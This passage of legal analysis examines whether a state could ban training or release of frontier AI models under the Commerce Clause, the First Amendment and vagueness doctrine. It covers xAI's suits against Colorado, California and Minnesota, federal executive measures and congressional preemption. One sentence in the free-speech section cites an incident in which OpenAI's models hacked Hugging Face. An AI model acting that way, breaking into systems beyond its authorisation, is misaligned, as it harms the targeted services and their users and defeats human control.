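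The Harvard Law Review essay finds support in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), where the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes some pornography sites check their visitors' ages. The justices recognized that the internet had changed since the 1990s. *Paxton* was a free speech case, so it does not directly settle anything about interstate trade, but courts have reasoned similarly about trade. Mezzina describes a dispute over a California law that required captions on CNN's online videos. California answered the Commerce Clause challenge by arguing that CNN could detect Californian visitors and show captions only to them.

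This reply works well for a sales ban on models that companies run on their own servers. A developer can block people in Franklin or offer them a smaller model. If its main model takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train and Franklin's limit is 10^26, even training a separate model from scratch, just under the limit, would require less than 20% more computation. That is expensive, but four justices in *Ross* thought this kind of choice sufficient. Some users would get around the block, so a sensible law would require only reasonable efforts to keep the larger model out.

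The reply fails for a ban that applies wherever training happens. A developer trains a model once and then sells it in every market, so knowing where its customers are does not help. It cannot train the model for Texans but not for people in Franklin. It could escape the ban only by giving up the training run or leaving Franklin altogether. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that existing state AI laws do not try to regulate conduct wholly outside the state, so it does not really defend a ban like this one.

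Developers who challenge a sales ban get less help from the fact that training happens once. Pig farmers similarly argued that because processors cut up each pig and send the parts to buyers in different states, even farmers who did not want to sell in California would have to follow its rules. Chief Justice John Roberts found this persuasive as evidence of a burden under *Pike*, but he agreed with the rest of the Court that effects outside the state do not automatically make a law invalid. A developer would still have to prove that the burden was clearly excessive compared with the benefit to Franklin.

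Developers that publish their weights would have the best chance of proving it. They cannot offer one model in Franklin and another elsewhere, because anyone can copy the larger model and take it there. If Franklin held them responsible for those copies, they could comply only by not publishing the model anywhere, and people in the other 49 states would lose access to it too.

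## Could a developer defeat a ban as a limit on speech or as too vague?

A developer would probably lose a free-speech challenge to a ban on training above a compute threshold, because the ban would apply regardless of what the model was meant to produce. No court appears to have ruled on such a ban. A ban on releasing models would be harder to defend. A vagueness challenge would be strong against a ban on "superintelligence" but weak against one that sets a compute threshold.

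The First Amendment bars states from abridging freedom of speech, and it protects companies as well as people. A developer must first show that the ban restricts speech. The court then decides how closely to examine the state's reasons, based mostly on whether the ban regulates what people say or what they do.

### Code, data, training and output

In the 1990s, the federal government required a license to export encryption software and counted posting it online as an export. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that his source code was speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The judges also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling to rehear the case and never replaced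 it, so it isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but thought the government could consider what the code makes a computer do.

These cases protect an engineer who publishes training code. They offer less protection to a company that wants to run that code, just as a chemist may publish a description of a reaction but still need a permit to carry it out. Publishing model weights falls somewhere in between. It is a form of communication, but nobody can read a trillion numbers, and people download weights almost entirely to run the model.

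A developer could also argue that training turns data into new information. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug marketers from using records of doctors' prescriptions, and said that creating and sharing information is speech. But the Court objected mainly that Vermont had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records, and it repeated that a rule about commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. A training ban that treated all data and developers alike would avoid that objection, but a ban that exempted models for medicine and not models for journalism might face it.

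The leading case on algorithms is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado, cites *Moody* for the much broader claim that companies engage in speech when they design, train and fine-tune a model. But the Court left open whether a feed is expressive if it responds only to users' behavior, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves the judgment to an AI tool.

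Lower courts are still deciding how far platforms' rights extend. In August 2026, a federal judge in California refused to protect Meta, TikTok and Google from a state law on addictive feeds for children while their lawsuits continue (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

The best-known ruling on chatbot output came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot had told him. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* (2025) contrasts her ruling with one in which a Georgia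 state court suggested that such output could be expressive. The case has settled, according to the newsletter midwesterncitizen's *When Chatbots Talk*, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her ruling.

Courts will probably protect much chatbot output. The digital rights group EFF warns in *Chatbot Output Can Reflect Human Expression* (2025) that without such protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. This objection is persuasive even if chatbots have no rights. xAI relies on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail even though the foreign senders had no First Amendment rights. But protecting output does not settle whether a state may limit the size of a training run.

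### Content or conduct

If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that laws rarely survive this test. California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed in 2011 because the state could not prove that the games caused the harm it feared.

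Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally. Under this test, the state needs an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it may not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. The Supreme Court used the test in 1968 to uphold a man's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. If a law does not restrict speech at all, any rational purpose is usually enough.

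| Ban | The developer's best speech argument | Likely scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute threshold | Choices made in training express the developer's views | Intermediate, or none |
| Selling access to models above the threshold | Residents lose access to the models' output | Intermediate |
| Publishing weights above the threshold | Publication is itself communication | Probably intermediate |
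| Releasing a model that explains how to make weapons | The ban depends on what the output conveys | Strict, or close to it |
| Releasing a model that expresses forbidden opinions | The state is censoring a viewpoint | Strict, and almost certainly invalid |

A state can best defend its training ban by arguing that the ban regulates a hazardous activity, regardless of what the resulting system produces. The ban would apply equally to a model for writing poetry and a model for trading stocks. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore where prostitution took place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court allowed Congress to ban an app with 170 million American users unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and accepted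 Congress's concern about data collection. A state could not expect as much deference on national security.

Developers have a good precedent in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth, so only 11 publishers paid in 1974. The Supreme Court struck down the tax, though it found no sign that legislators wanted to censor anyone. A developer could argue that AI needs computing power as newspapers need paper and ink, and that a ban with a high computing threshold also burdens only a few companies.

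The comparison with Minnesota's tax is weaker than it looks, because Minnesota could have raised revenue by taxing businesses in general, while a state that fears large training runs has to restrict them. A developer can also express its opinions through a smaller model. In one of xAI's own examples, a basketball fan in Oklahoma City trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić. Fine-tuning of that kind can take less than a millionth of the computation that a 10^26 threshold allows.

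Under intermediate scrutiny, the state would still have to show that the danger was real, not conjectural. It could cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, but a developer would ask why disclosure rules were not enough. The developer could quote Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which defends a California disclosure law and calls such requirements the "lightest touch" regulation available. The state could answer that reporting on a dangerous model does not reverse the decision to build it.

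A release ban is more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge if it depends on what a model tells people, but the state might still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a stricter test than it had in the draft card case and still upheld a federal ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice. A licensing system like the one in New York's A 3356 would raise the problem in *Bernstein* again, because an official could refuse a license on grounds as loose as the applicant's character.

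### xAI's challenge to Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required developers of "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It did not ban training. Each violation carried a penalty of $20,000. The legislature had postponed the law to June 30, 2026, and on April 9 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to stop it.

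xAI's main claim was that the law would force it to retrain its chatbot, Grok, to reflect the state's opinions about fairness. The law exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, which xAI called discrimination between viewpoints. The company also objected to having to publish statements about bias. It claimed that the law was too vague, denied equal protection and interfered with interstate commerce.

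On April 24 the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. It made no free-speech claim. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the motion the same day, because federal law gives the department a right to join equal protection cases that it certifies as important to the public.

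The three parties also asked the court that day to halt enforcement. Weiser had little reason to oppose the request, since he had called the law "really problematic" the previous August and legislators were about to rewrite it. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on April 27. The order, as given in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's injunction request, which xAI has yet to file. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI.

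Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the annual impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Developers must instead tell the businesses that use their systems what the systems are for, what kinds of data trained them and what limitations they have. Those businesses must notify people before using automated tools to materially influence important decisions about them. Anyone who receives an unfavorable decision can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review.

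The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general still can't enforce it. Colorado adopted the detailed rules on November 19, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), and xAI has 28 days from their "final adoption" to seek an injunction. The deadline is December 17 if that means the November date, but January or later if it means the date the rules become final, which is 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) points out that xAI may decide not to file. Colorado would then presumably have to ask the court to lift the halt on enforcement.

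No court had reached the merits of xAI's case by mid-November, so it is not a precedent for or against a training ban. xAI's best arguments depended on the law's concern with what models produce and its exemption for a favored viewpoint, and a training ban with a compute threshold would have neither. The company's claim that every choice in developing Grok is expressive would threaten a training ban, but no judge in the case has accepted it. The case does show that a developer can delay a law for months without proving anything, if the attorney general agrees.

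xAI has done worse against states that resisted. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny and thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning eventually, but had not shown that it was likely to. xAI appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit in July.

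One part of Bernal's reasoning would help a state defend a training ban. xAI quoted a labor group's complaint about biased data as evidence that California wanted to influence what models say. Bernal gave the quotation little weight because it came from a supporter of the bill, not a legislator or the bill's text. By the same reasoning, a campaigner's remark about silencing chatbots would be weak evidence that a state set a compute threshold to censor speech.

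xAI challenged Minnesota's use ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. It sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The court refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the bill to sue, and did not discuss whether the ban violates the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

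### Fair notice

A law violates the Constitution's guarantee of due process if it is so vague that an ordinary person cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can punish whomever they like. Courts apply this rule more strictly to criminal laws and laws that affect speech than to ordinary business regulation.

Suppose Franklin made it a felony to train a system that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, the definition in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. A developer could ask which tasks count, how many exceptions "essentially all" allows and how large a margin is significant. A model might prove theorems that no mathematician could and still be poor at planning a wedding. Two honest prosecutors with the same test results could disagree about whether training that model was a felony.

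The developer would also complain that it cannot know before training what a model will be able to do, but that is a different problem from vagueness. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear what fact makes someone guilty, not when that fact is hard to prove. Franklin could reduce the unfairness by punishing only people who knew their system would cross the line. But hardly anyone would know that before training, so the state would struggle to convict.

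A compute threshold largely avoids both problems. A developer can calculate beforehand that training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would exceed a limit of 10^26 operations, and that cutting the data to 16 trillion tokens would keep it legal at 9.6 × 10^25. Some questions would remain, such as whether abandoned runs count, but a few hard cases do not make a law void. Courts also expect companies to understand the terms of their own industry. Bernal was not persuaded by xAI's complaint that California had not defined "dataset", because xAI used the word without difficulty in its own filing.

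Critics of compute thresholds point out that they can miss dangerous models and catch harmless ones. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 9 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 in two years and become legal. Such errors do not make the law vague, but they help a developer argue that it restricts more speech than necessary and misses the real threat. Intermediate scrutiny does not require a perfect measure, so the state would probably do better to defend a crude number than an exact description of superintelligence that nobody can apply.

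Release bans can rely more on judgment because the model already exists and people can test it. The phrase "unreasonable risk" in California's vetoed bill and New York's original act is loose, but the Supreme Court said in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. A state that wanted more certainty could name the tests a model must pass and the scores that would bar its release.

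Franklin could also let an agency lower the compute threshold as training methods improved. The agency would have to announce each change in advance and exempt runs already under way. Otherwise, a developer might be three months into a four-month run when its work became a crime.

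## What can the federal executive do about a state ban without Congress?

The president cannot cancel a state ban on AI by order. His officials can challenge it in court, try to withhold federal money, pressure state politicians, and claim that the ban does not apply to the federal government's own work. By December 2026 the Trump administration had joined one lawsuit against a state AI law and filed its views in another. It does not appear to have started its own lawsuit or taken money from any state because of an AI law.

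### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

The rule that federal law overrides state law covers statutes and treaties, but not the president's policies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, Texas's refusal to follow an instruction from President George W. Bush. Bush had told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling that the United States must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican nationals whom officials had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The Court found that no statute let the president set aside the state's rules on appeals, even to honor an international obligation.

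Presidents have a little more power when they negotiate with other countries. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe in the Nazi era. The Court held that the law interfered with agreements the president had made with European governments to settle Nazi-era insurance claims. The administration could cite that case against a training ban and argue that the ban weakens the country in its competition with China. But *Garamendi* depended on signed agreements, and in *Medellín* the Court treated it as a narrow precedent about settling claims. If competition with China were enough without an agreement, a president could override almost any state rule on industry.

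Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), assigns tasks to federal officials, most with deadlines.

| Task | What the order requires | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; now part of a wider task force |
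| Commerce Department list | Name "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Apparently unpublished |
| Broadband money | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some funds | March 11, 2026, for the notice | No sign that a state has lost money |
| Other grants | Decide whether agencies can attach conditions about AI laws | None | No sign that a state has lost money |
| Federal disclosure standard | Have the Federal Communications Commission consider a standard that overrides state law | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
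| Federal Trade Commission statement | Explain when federal law displaces state laws that alter AI models' truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; apparently not final |

The order also asks the president's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI rules. The draft may not propose to override lawful state rules on child safety, the states' own use of AI, or data centers (except through general changes to permitting). These exceptions limit only the draft, so the task force could still challenge a data center moratorium in court.

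### The litigation task force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in a one-page Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's job was to challenge state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. Commerce Department officials were to refer laws to it. Mondaq's legal analysis, *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, explains that creating the task force did not change any company's legal duties.

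The department does best in such cases when Congress has already legislated. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down three parts of an Arizona immigration law, largely because Congress had written detailed immigration statutes. No comparable statute covers the training of AI models. The department would therefore have to challenge Franklin's training ban mainly under the Commerce Clause, which is a weak argument if the ban covers only training inside Franklin.

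Without action by Congress, the Justice Department can challenge a state AI law in court when it has a constitutional claim, but the president has no free-standing authority to punish states for their AI laws. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, was therefore only partly right when he said in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that the president has no free-standing authority to do either without Congress. Three months later, the department joined xAI's case against Colorado.

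The administration has gone to court over a state AI law. In April 2026, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department had intervened in xAI's case. The department did not start that case, and its announcement quoted the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions without mentioning the task force, but an intervenor becomes a full party. An Associated Press article published in June, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026), was therefore wrong to suggest that the administration had stayed out of court when it reported no indication that the White House had carried out its threat to go to court or withhold money.

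The department took a smaller step in August, in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on tools that make nude images of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which let it give its views without becoming a party. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*, the department argued that federal law on such images is narrower, punishing only people who act knowingly and covering adults only if they did not consent. It warned against heavy state rules but took no position on whether the judge should block the ban. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office also makes him the task force's vice chair, signed the filing.

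On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's use ban, which nearly every state legislator had supported. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest favored the state "steeply", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On October 2, the Eighth Circuit halted enforcement while xAI appeals. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so it is unclear whether the federal filing contributed to the pause.

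The department has since folded the task force's work into a larger group. On November 5 it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate criminal and civil cases across the department, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The original group's only job was to fight state laws, while the new one is also supposed to pursue foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI. The new group will coordinate civil lawsuits that the department starts, so the department could still sue states, but the group's lawyers will have much other work.

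### The missing list and the broadband money

Other parts of the order depend on the Commerce Department's list. The broadband penalty applies to states whose laws are on it, and the Federal Communications Commission's deadline runs from the list's publication. The list had not appeared by the time of the Colorado intervention in late April, or soon after it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The delay may be politically useful, since a state that doesn't know whether its law will be listed has reason to be cautious about passing another.

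The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, for which Congress set aside about $42 billion in 2021. The order makes states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the money states have left after paying to build internet networks. It does so "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", though that extent may be small.

Congress can attach conditions to federal money, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The justices said such conditions must be clear, must relate to the purpose of the money, and must not amount to compulsion. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress went too far by threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid money, which was more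 than 10% of an average state's budget.

A state that lost broadband money probably wouldn't win by arguing that the federal government had coerced it. The sums are large, but they are paid once and are small compared with the budget of a state like New York or California. Its better argument would be that Congress never set the condition. The 2021 statute contains nothing about state AI laws, and a president can't add conditions to a spending law on his own. Federal courts used this reasoning in Trump's first term to stop him from withholding grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers.

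The administration would reply that the statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over the remaining funds. The order links AI laws to broadband by asserting that inconsistent AI laws threaten applications that need fast networks. That link is weak for any AI law and weaker for a training ban, since a rural household can use a fast connection whether or not anyone trains a frontier model in its state.

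The Supreme Court said in *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1981) that Congress may not surprise states with conditions after they have accepted federal money. An agency would face the same problem if it tried to rewrite grant agreements that a state had already signed. It could do more with future discretionary grants, where officials choose among applicants.

For those grants, the order tells agencies to consider asking states that already have AI laws to sign binding agreements not to enforce them while they receive the money. If Franklin signed, its ban would remain law, but the attorney general would stop enforcing it. Franklin's constitution would determine whether the governor could sign without the legislature, and the agreement might not stop private lawsuits.

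Courts have blocked other threats to funding. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge in Virginia barred the administration from cutting off more than $10 million to an association of motor vehicle agencies that would not hand over drivers' personal data. The case did not involve AI, but it suggests that a state could get quick relief if officials used existing grants to punish it.

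### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, it proposed a policy statement on how that ban applies to AI. The theory, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, is that consumers expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company may deceive them by deliberately steering the system away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with state law. A state law that required this would then conflict with Section 5, and federal law would prevail.

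Lawyers call this implied preemption, because Congress has not expressly said that it wants to displace state law. Courts find it when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI act as its example of a law that is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already repealed the act by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

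EFF (2026) objected in a joint comment that the FTC was exceeding its authority and could not displace state AI laws that Congress had left alone. It also argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) similarly objected that the FTC was exceeding its authority, and added that the agency had failed to show why obeying a state law is deceptive. *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (Miller and Whitford, 2026) reports that some people who want federal law to override state AI rules also doubted that the proposal would work.

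The FTC can defend its authority by saying that it is only describing what the FTC Act already does, and if a state ordered companies to lie to their customers, the act might well displace that order. But a policy statement does not bind courts, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A company could also usually avoid the conflict by telling its customers what it had changed. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the proposal as aimed at companies that distort outputs toward undisclosed objectives, so a clear notice might let a company obey both laws.

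Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly affect a ban on AI development. A company that obeys a training ban has no model whose answers could mislead anyone. A release ban keeps a product off the market but does not make its output less accurate. The closest case would be a state law that allowed a model's release only if the model refused to explain how to make a pathogen. An open refusal is not a false answer, so Section 5 would probably not override that law either. Public comments closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

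### Utah's HB 286

The administration may have achieved more by writing a letter. Early in 2026, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google, was sponsoring HB 286 in Utah's legislature. The bill would have required developers of frontier models to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children, and to report safety incidents. It would also have barred them from punishing employees who raised concerns. It would not have banned training or release. Its requirements resembled those of the disclosure laws in California and New York, with child protection added.

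In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it opposed HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The letter had no legal force, so the legislature could still have passed the bill. Federal officials would then have needed a lawsuit or a lawful funding condition to counter it. The bill died in the session that ended in March without reaching the governor, though accounts differ on which chamber stopped it.

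If the letter worked, it was because Republicans control Utah's legislature and few of their leaders want a public fight with a Republican president. The leaders could also kill the bill without voting against child safety, by not bringing it up before the session ended. Many bills die that way without White House involvement, so the letter may not have been decisive. The episode does show that the order's exception for child safety gave little protection to a bill that also included rules for frontier developers.

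Fiefia won his election later that year, so defying the White House did not end his career. The Los Angeles Times article describes a growing split between Republican leaders who support AI safeguards and those who cite the president's order when they block them. The president has much less influence over a Democratic legislature, where his opposition may even help a bill.

National figures suggest that federal pressure changed the subjects of state AI laws more than their number. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, against 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states that had passed at least one fell from 39 to 29, partly because a few legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only in odd years. Babwah Brennen also found a shift toward child safety, data centers and consumer protection.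 The order directed its drafters to leave two of those subjects to the states.

He found no simple link between a state's broadband money and its restraint in passing AI laws. States that had passed AI laws stood to receive $742 million on average, against $921 million for those that had not, but he expected the gap to reverse once California passed a law. He also saw little difference between states under Republican and Democratic control. Legislators may have turned to chatbots and data centers because voters were complaining about them, in which case they would have done so without an executive order.

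### Work for the federal government

The executive's legal position is much stronger when a state ban obstructs the federal government's own AI work. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or the companies it deals with. The doctrine comes from the Constitution, so the president does not need a new statute to rely on it.

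The Supreme Court applied the rule against discrimination in *United States v. Washington* (2022). The case concerned the Hanford site, where the federal government made plutonium for nuclear weapons and private contractors are now cleaning up. In 2018 Washington State made it easier for sick Hanford workers to win compensation by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. The law covered only people who worked there for federal contractors. The Court unanimously struck it down because it imposed costs on the federal government that state and private employers did not have to bear. Congress had allowed states to apply their compensation laws on federal land, but it had not clearly allowed them to single out the government.

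A ban on training models for the Pentagon would fail for the same reason, and an exemption that a state gave only itself might fail too. If New York exempted its own Empire AI consortium from the pause on data center permits but not a similar federal research center, the Justice Department would have a good discrimination claim.

A state law can also be invalid without singling anyone out. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that banned private detention centers, which held almost all immigration detainees in the state. The court ruled 8–3 that the law was probably invalid when applied to those centers, because it would let California override the federal government's decision about how to detain people. The dissenters answered that the law regulated private companies, which do not become part of the government by contracting with it. Their objection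 has some force, since states routinely apply tax and safety laws to federal contractors. The majority thought a ban was different because it would stop the federal activity altogether.

Suppose Franklin contains a national laboratory that the Energy Department owns and a university operates. The training ban would almost certainly not apply to models the laboratory trains for the department. The Supreme Court said in *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988) that a state cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even if a contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows the regulation.

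In the Clean Air Act, Congress required federal facilities to obey state air pollution rules, including permit requirements, much as private ones do. A data center moratorium that works by withholding air permits might therefore delay a new federal computing center, even though a state ban on AI training could not apply to it. The president can exempt a federal facility from most of those rules if he decides that the country's paramount interest requires it.

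In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, as places where companies could build AI data centers. Whether a state ban applies to a private data center on federal land depends on whether the land is an enclave, where the state has given up most of its power to make laws. State laws passed after that transfer of power usually don't apply in the enclave unless Congress or the terms of the transfer allow it, so a company could train a model there despite a ban that Franklin passed in 2027. On most other federal land, state law still applies to private businesses. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. A company that merely rented such land to train a commercial model would probably have to obey Franklin's ban.

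The hardest case is a company that trains one model in Franklin both to fulfill a defense contract and to sell to the public. The contract does not make the company immune from state law. In *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania enforce its minimum milk prices against a dairy that supplied an army camp, even though the Army would pay more. Franklin would argue that its ban is the same kind of general rule. The company would rely on *GEO Group*, because a ban prevents the work instead of raising its price.

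The outcome might depend on whether the Pentagon could get the model another way. Immigration authorities had few alternatives to private detention centers in California, but a company with data centers in several states could train the same model in Virginia, so the ban might delay the Pentagon by a few weeks and raise its expenses somewhat. If the model was secret and the only site cleared for the work was in Franklin, the company's case would be much stronger.

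If the company won, protecting its military work would also give it a finished commercial product, because a training run produces one set of weights. Franklin could prevent this by exempting training for the federal government but forbidding the company to sell the resulting model in the state. This would not interfere with the Pentagon's use of the model. Without the sales ban, developers would have a reason to seek small defense contracts as protection from the training ban, and an administration that wanted to help them could sign as many as its budget allowed.

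Licensing raises a similar problem. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that a builder working on an Air Force base did not need an Arkansas contractor's license, because requiring one would let the state review the federal government's choice of contractor. A state that required licenses for AI developers would probably have to exempt their federal work.

### Export controls

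Congress has given the executive far more power over developers than over states. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to export sensitive goods, software or technology. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department could therefore restrict a company that offers a model worldwide, and the company would have little chance to contest the decision in court, because the act excludes most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency.

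On June 12, 2026, the department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

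For 19 days, an administration that opposes state restrictions on AI used export controls to impose something close to a release ban on one company. It acted faster than any legislature could, and it didn't matter which state the company was in or how far a state's laws can reach beyond its borders. But an export control cannot free a developer from a state ban. If Franklin forbade the sale of a model, a federal export license would not let the company sell it there. Export controls are also a poor substitute for a training ban, since a company can generally still train a model in the United States and let its American staff use it for research.

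## What could Congress do to a state ban?

Congress could override a state training ban with one clear sentence in a statute. As of December 2026 it had not passed one, and the proposals it has considered would treat such a ban differently. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules. The leading House bill of 2026 would displace state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but probably leave a plain ban on training in force. Another bill would impose a federal ban on the most dangerous AI development.

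### Express, field and conflict preemption

Congress can use express preemption, which means writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, as it did in 1978 for airlines' prices, routes and services. If it did the same for AI training, the fictional state of Franklin could no longer enforce its ban on training above 10^26 operations, however good its evidence of danger. Any lawsuit would be about the statute's wording. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that judges should read such clauses by their ordinary meaning, without favoring the states.

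Courts can infer field preemption without such a clause when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room to regulate. Even a state rule identical to the federal one is then invalid. Franklin currently faces little risk of field preemption because Congress has passed no law on how companies train frontier models.

Conflict preemption is the kind the FTC claimed against Colorado's AI act. A developer can nearly always obey both a state training ban and federal law by not training, unless a federal order requires it to produce the model. Most disputes would therefore be about whether the ban obstructs Congress's goals. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal safety officials had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. The Supreme Court ruled that an injured driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because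 such lawsuits would take away that choice. A developer could rely on *Geier* if Congress deliberately let companies train large models under certain conditions, but not merely because Congress had done nothing.

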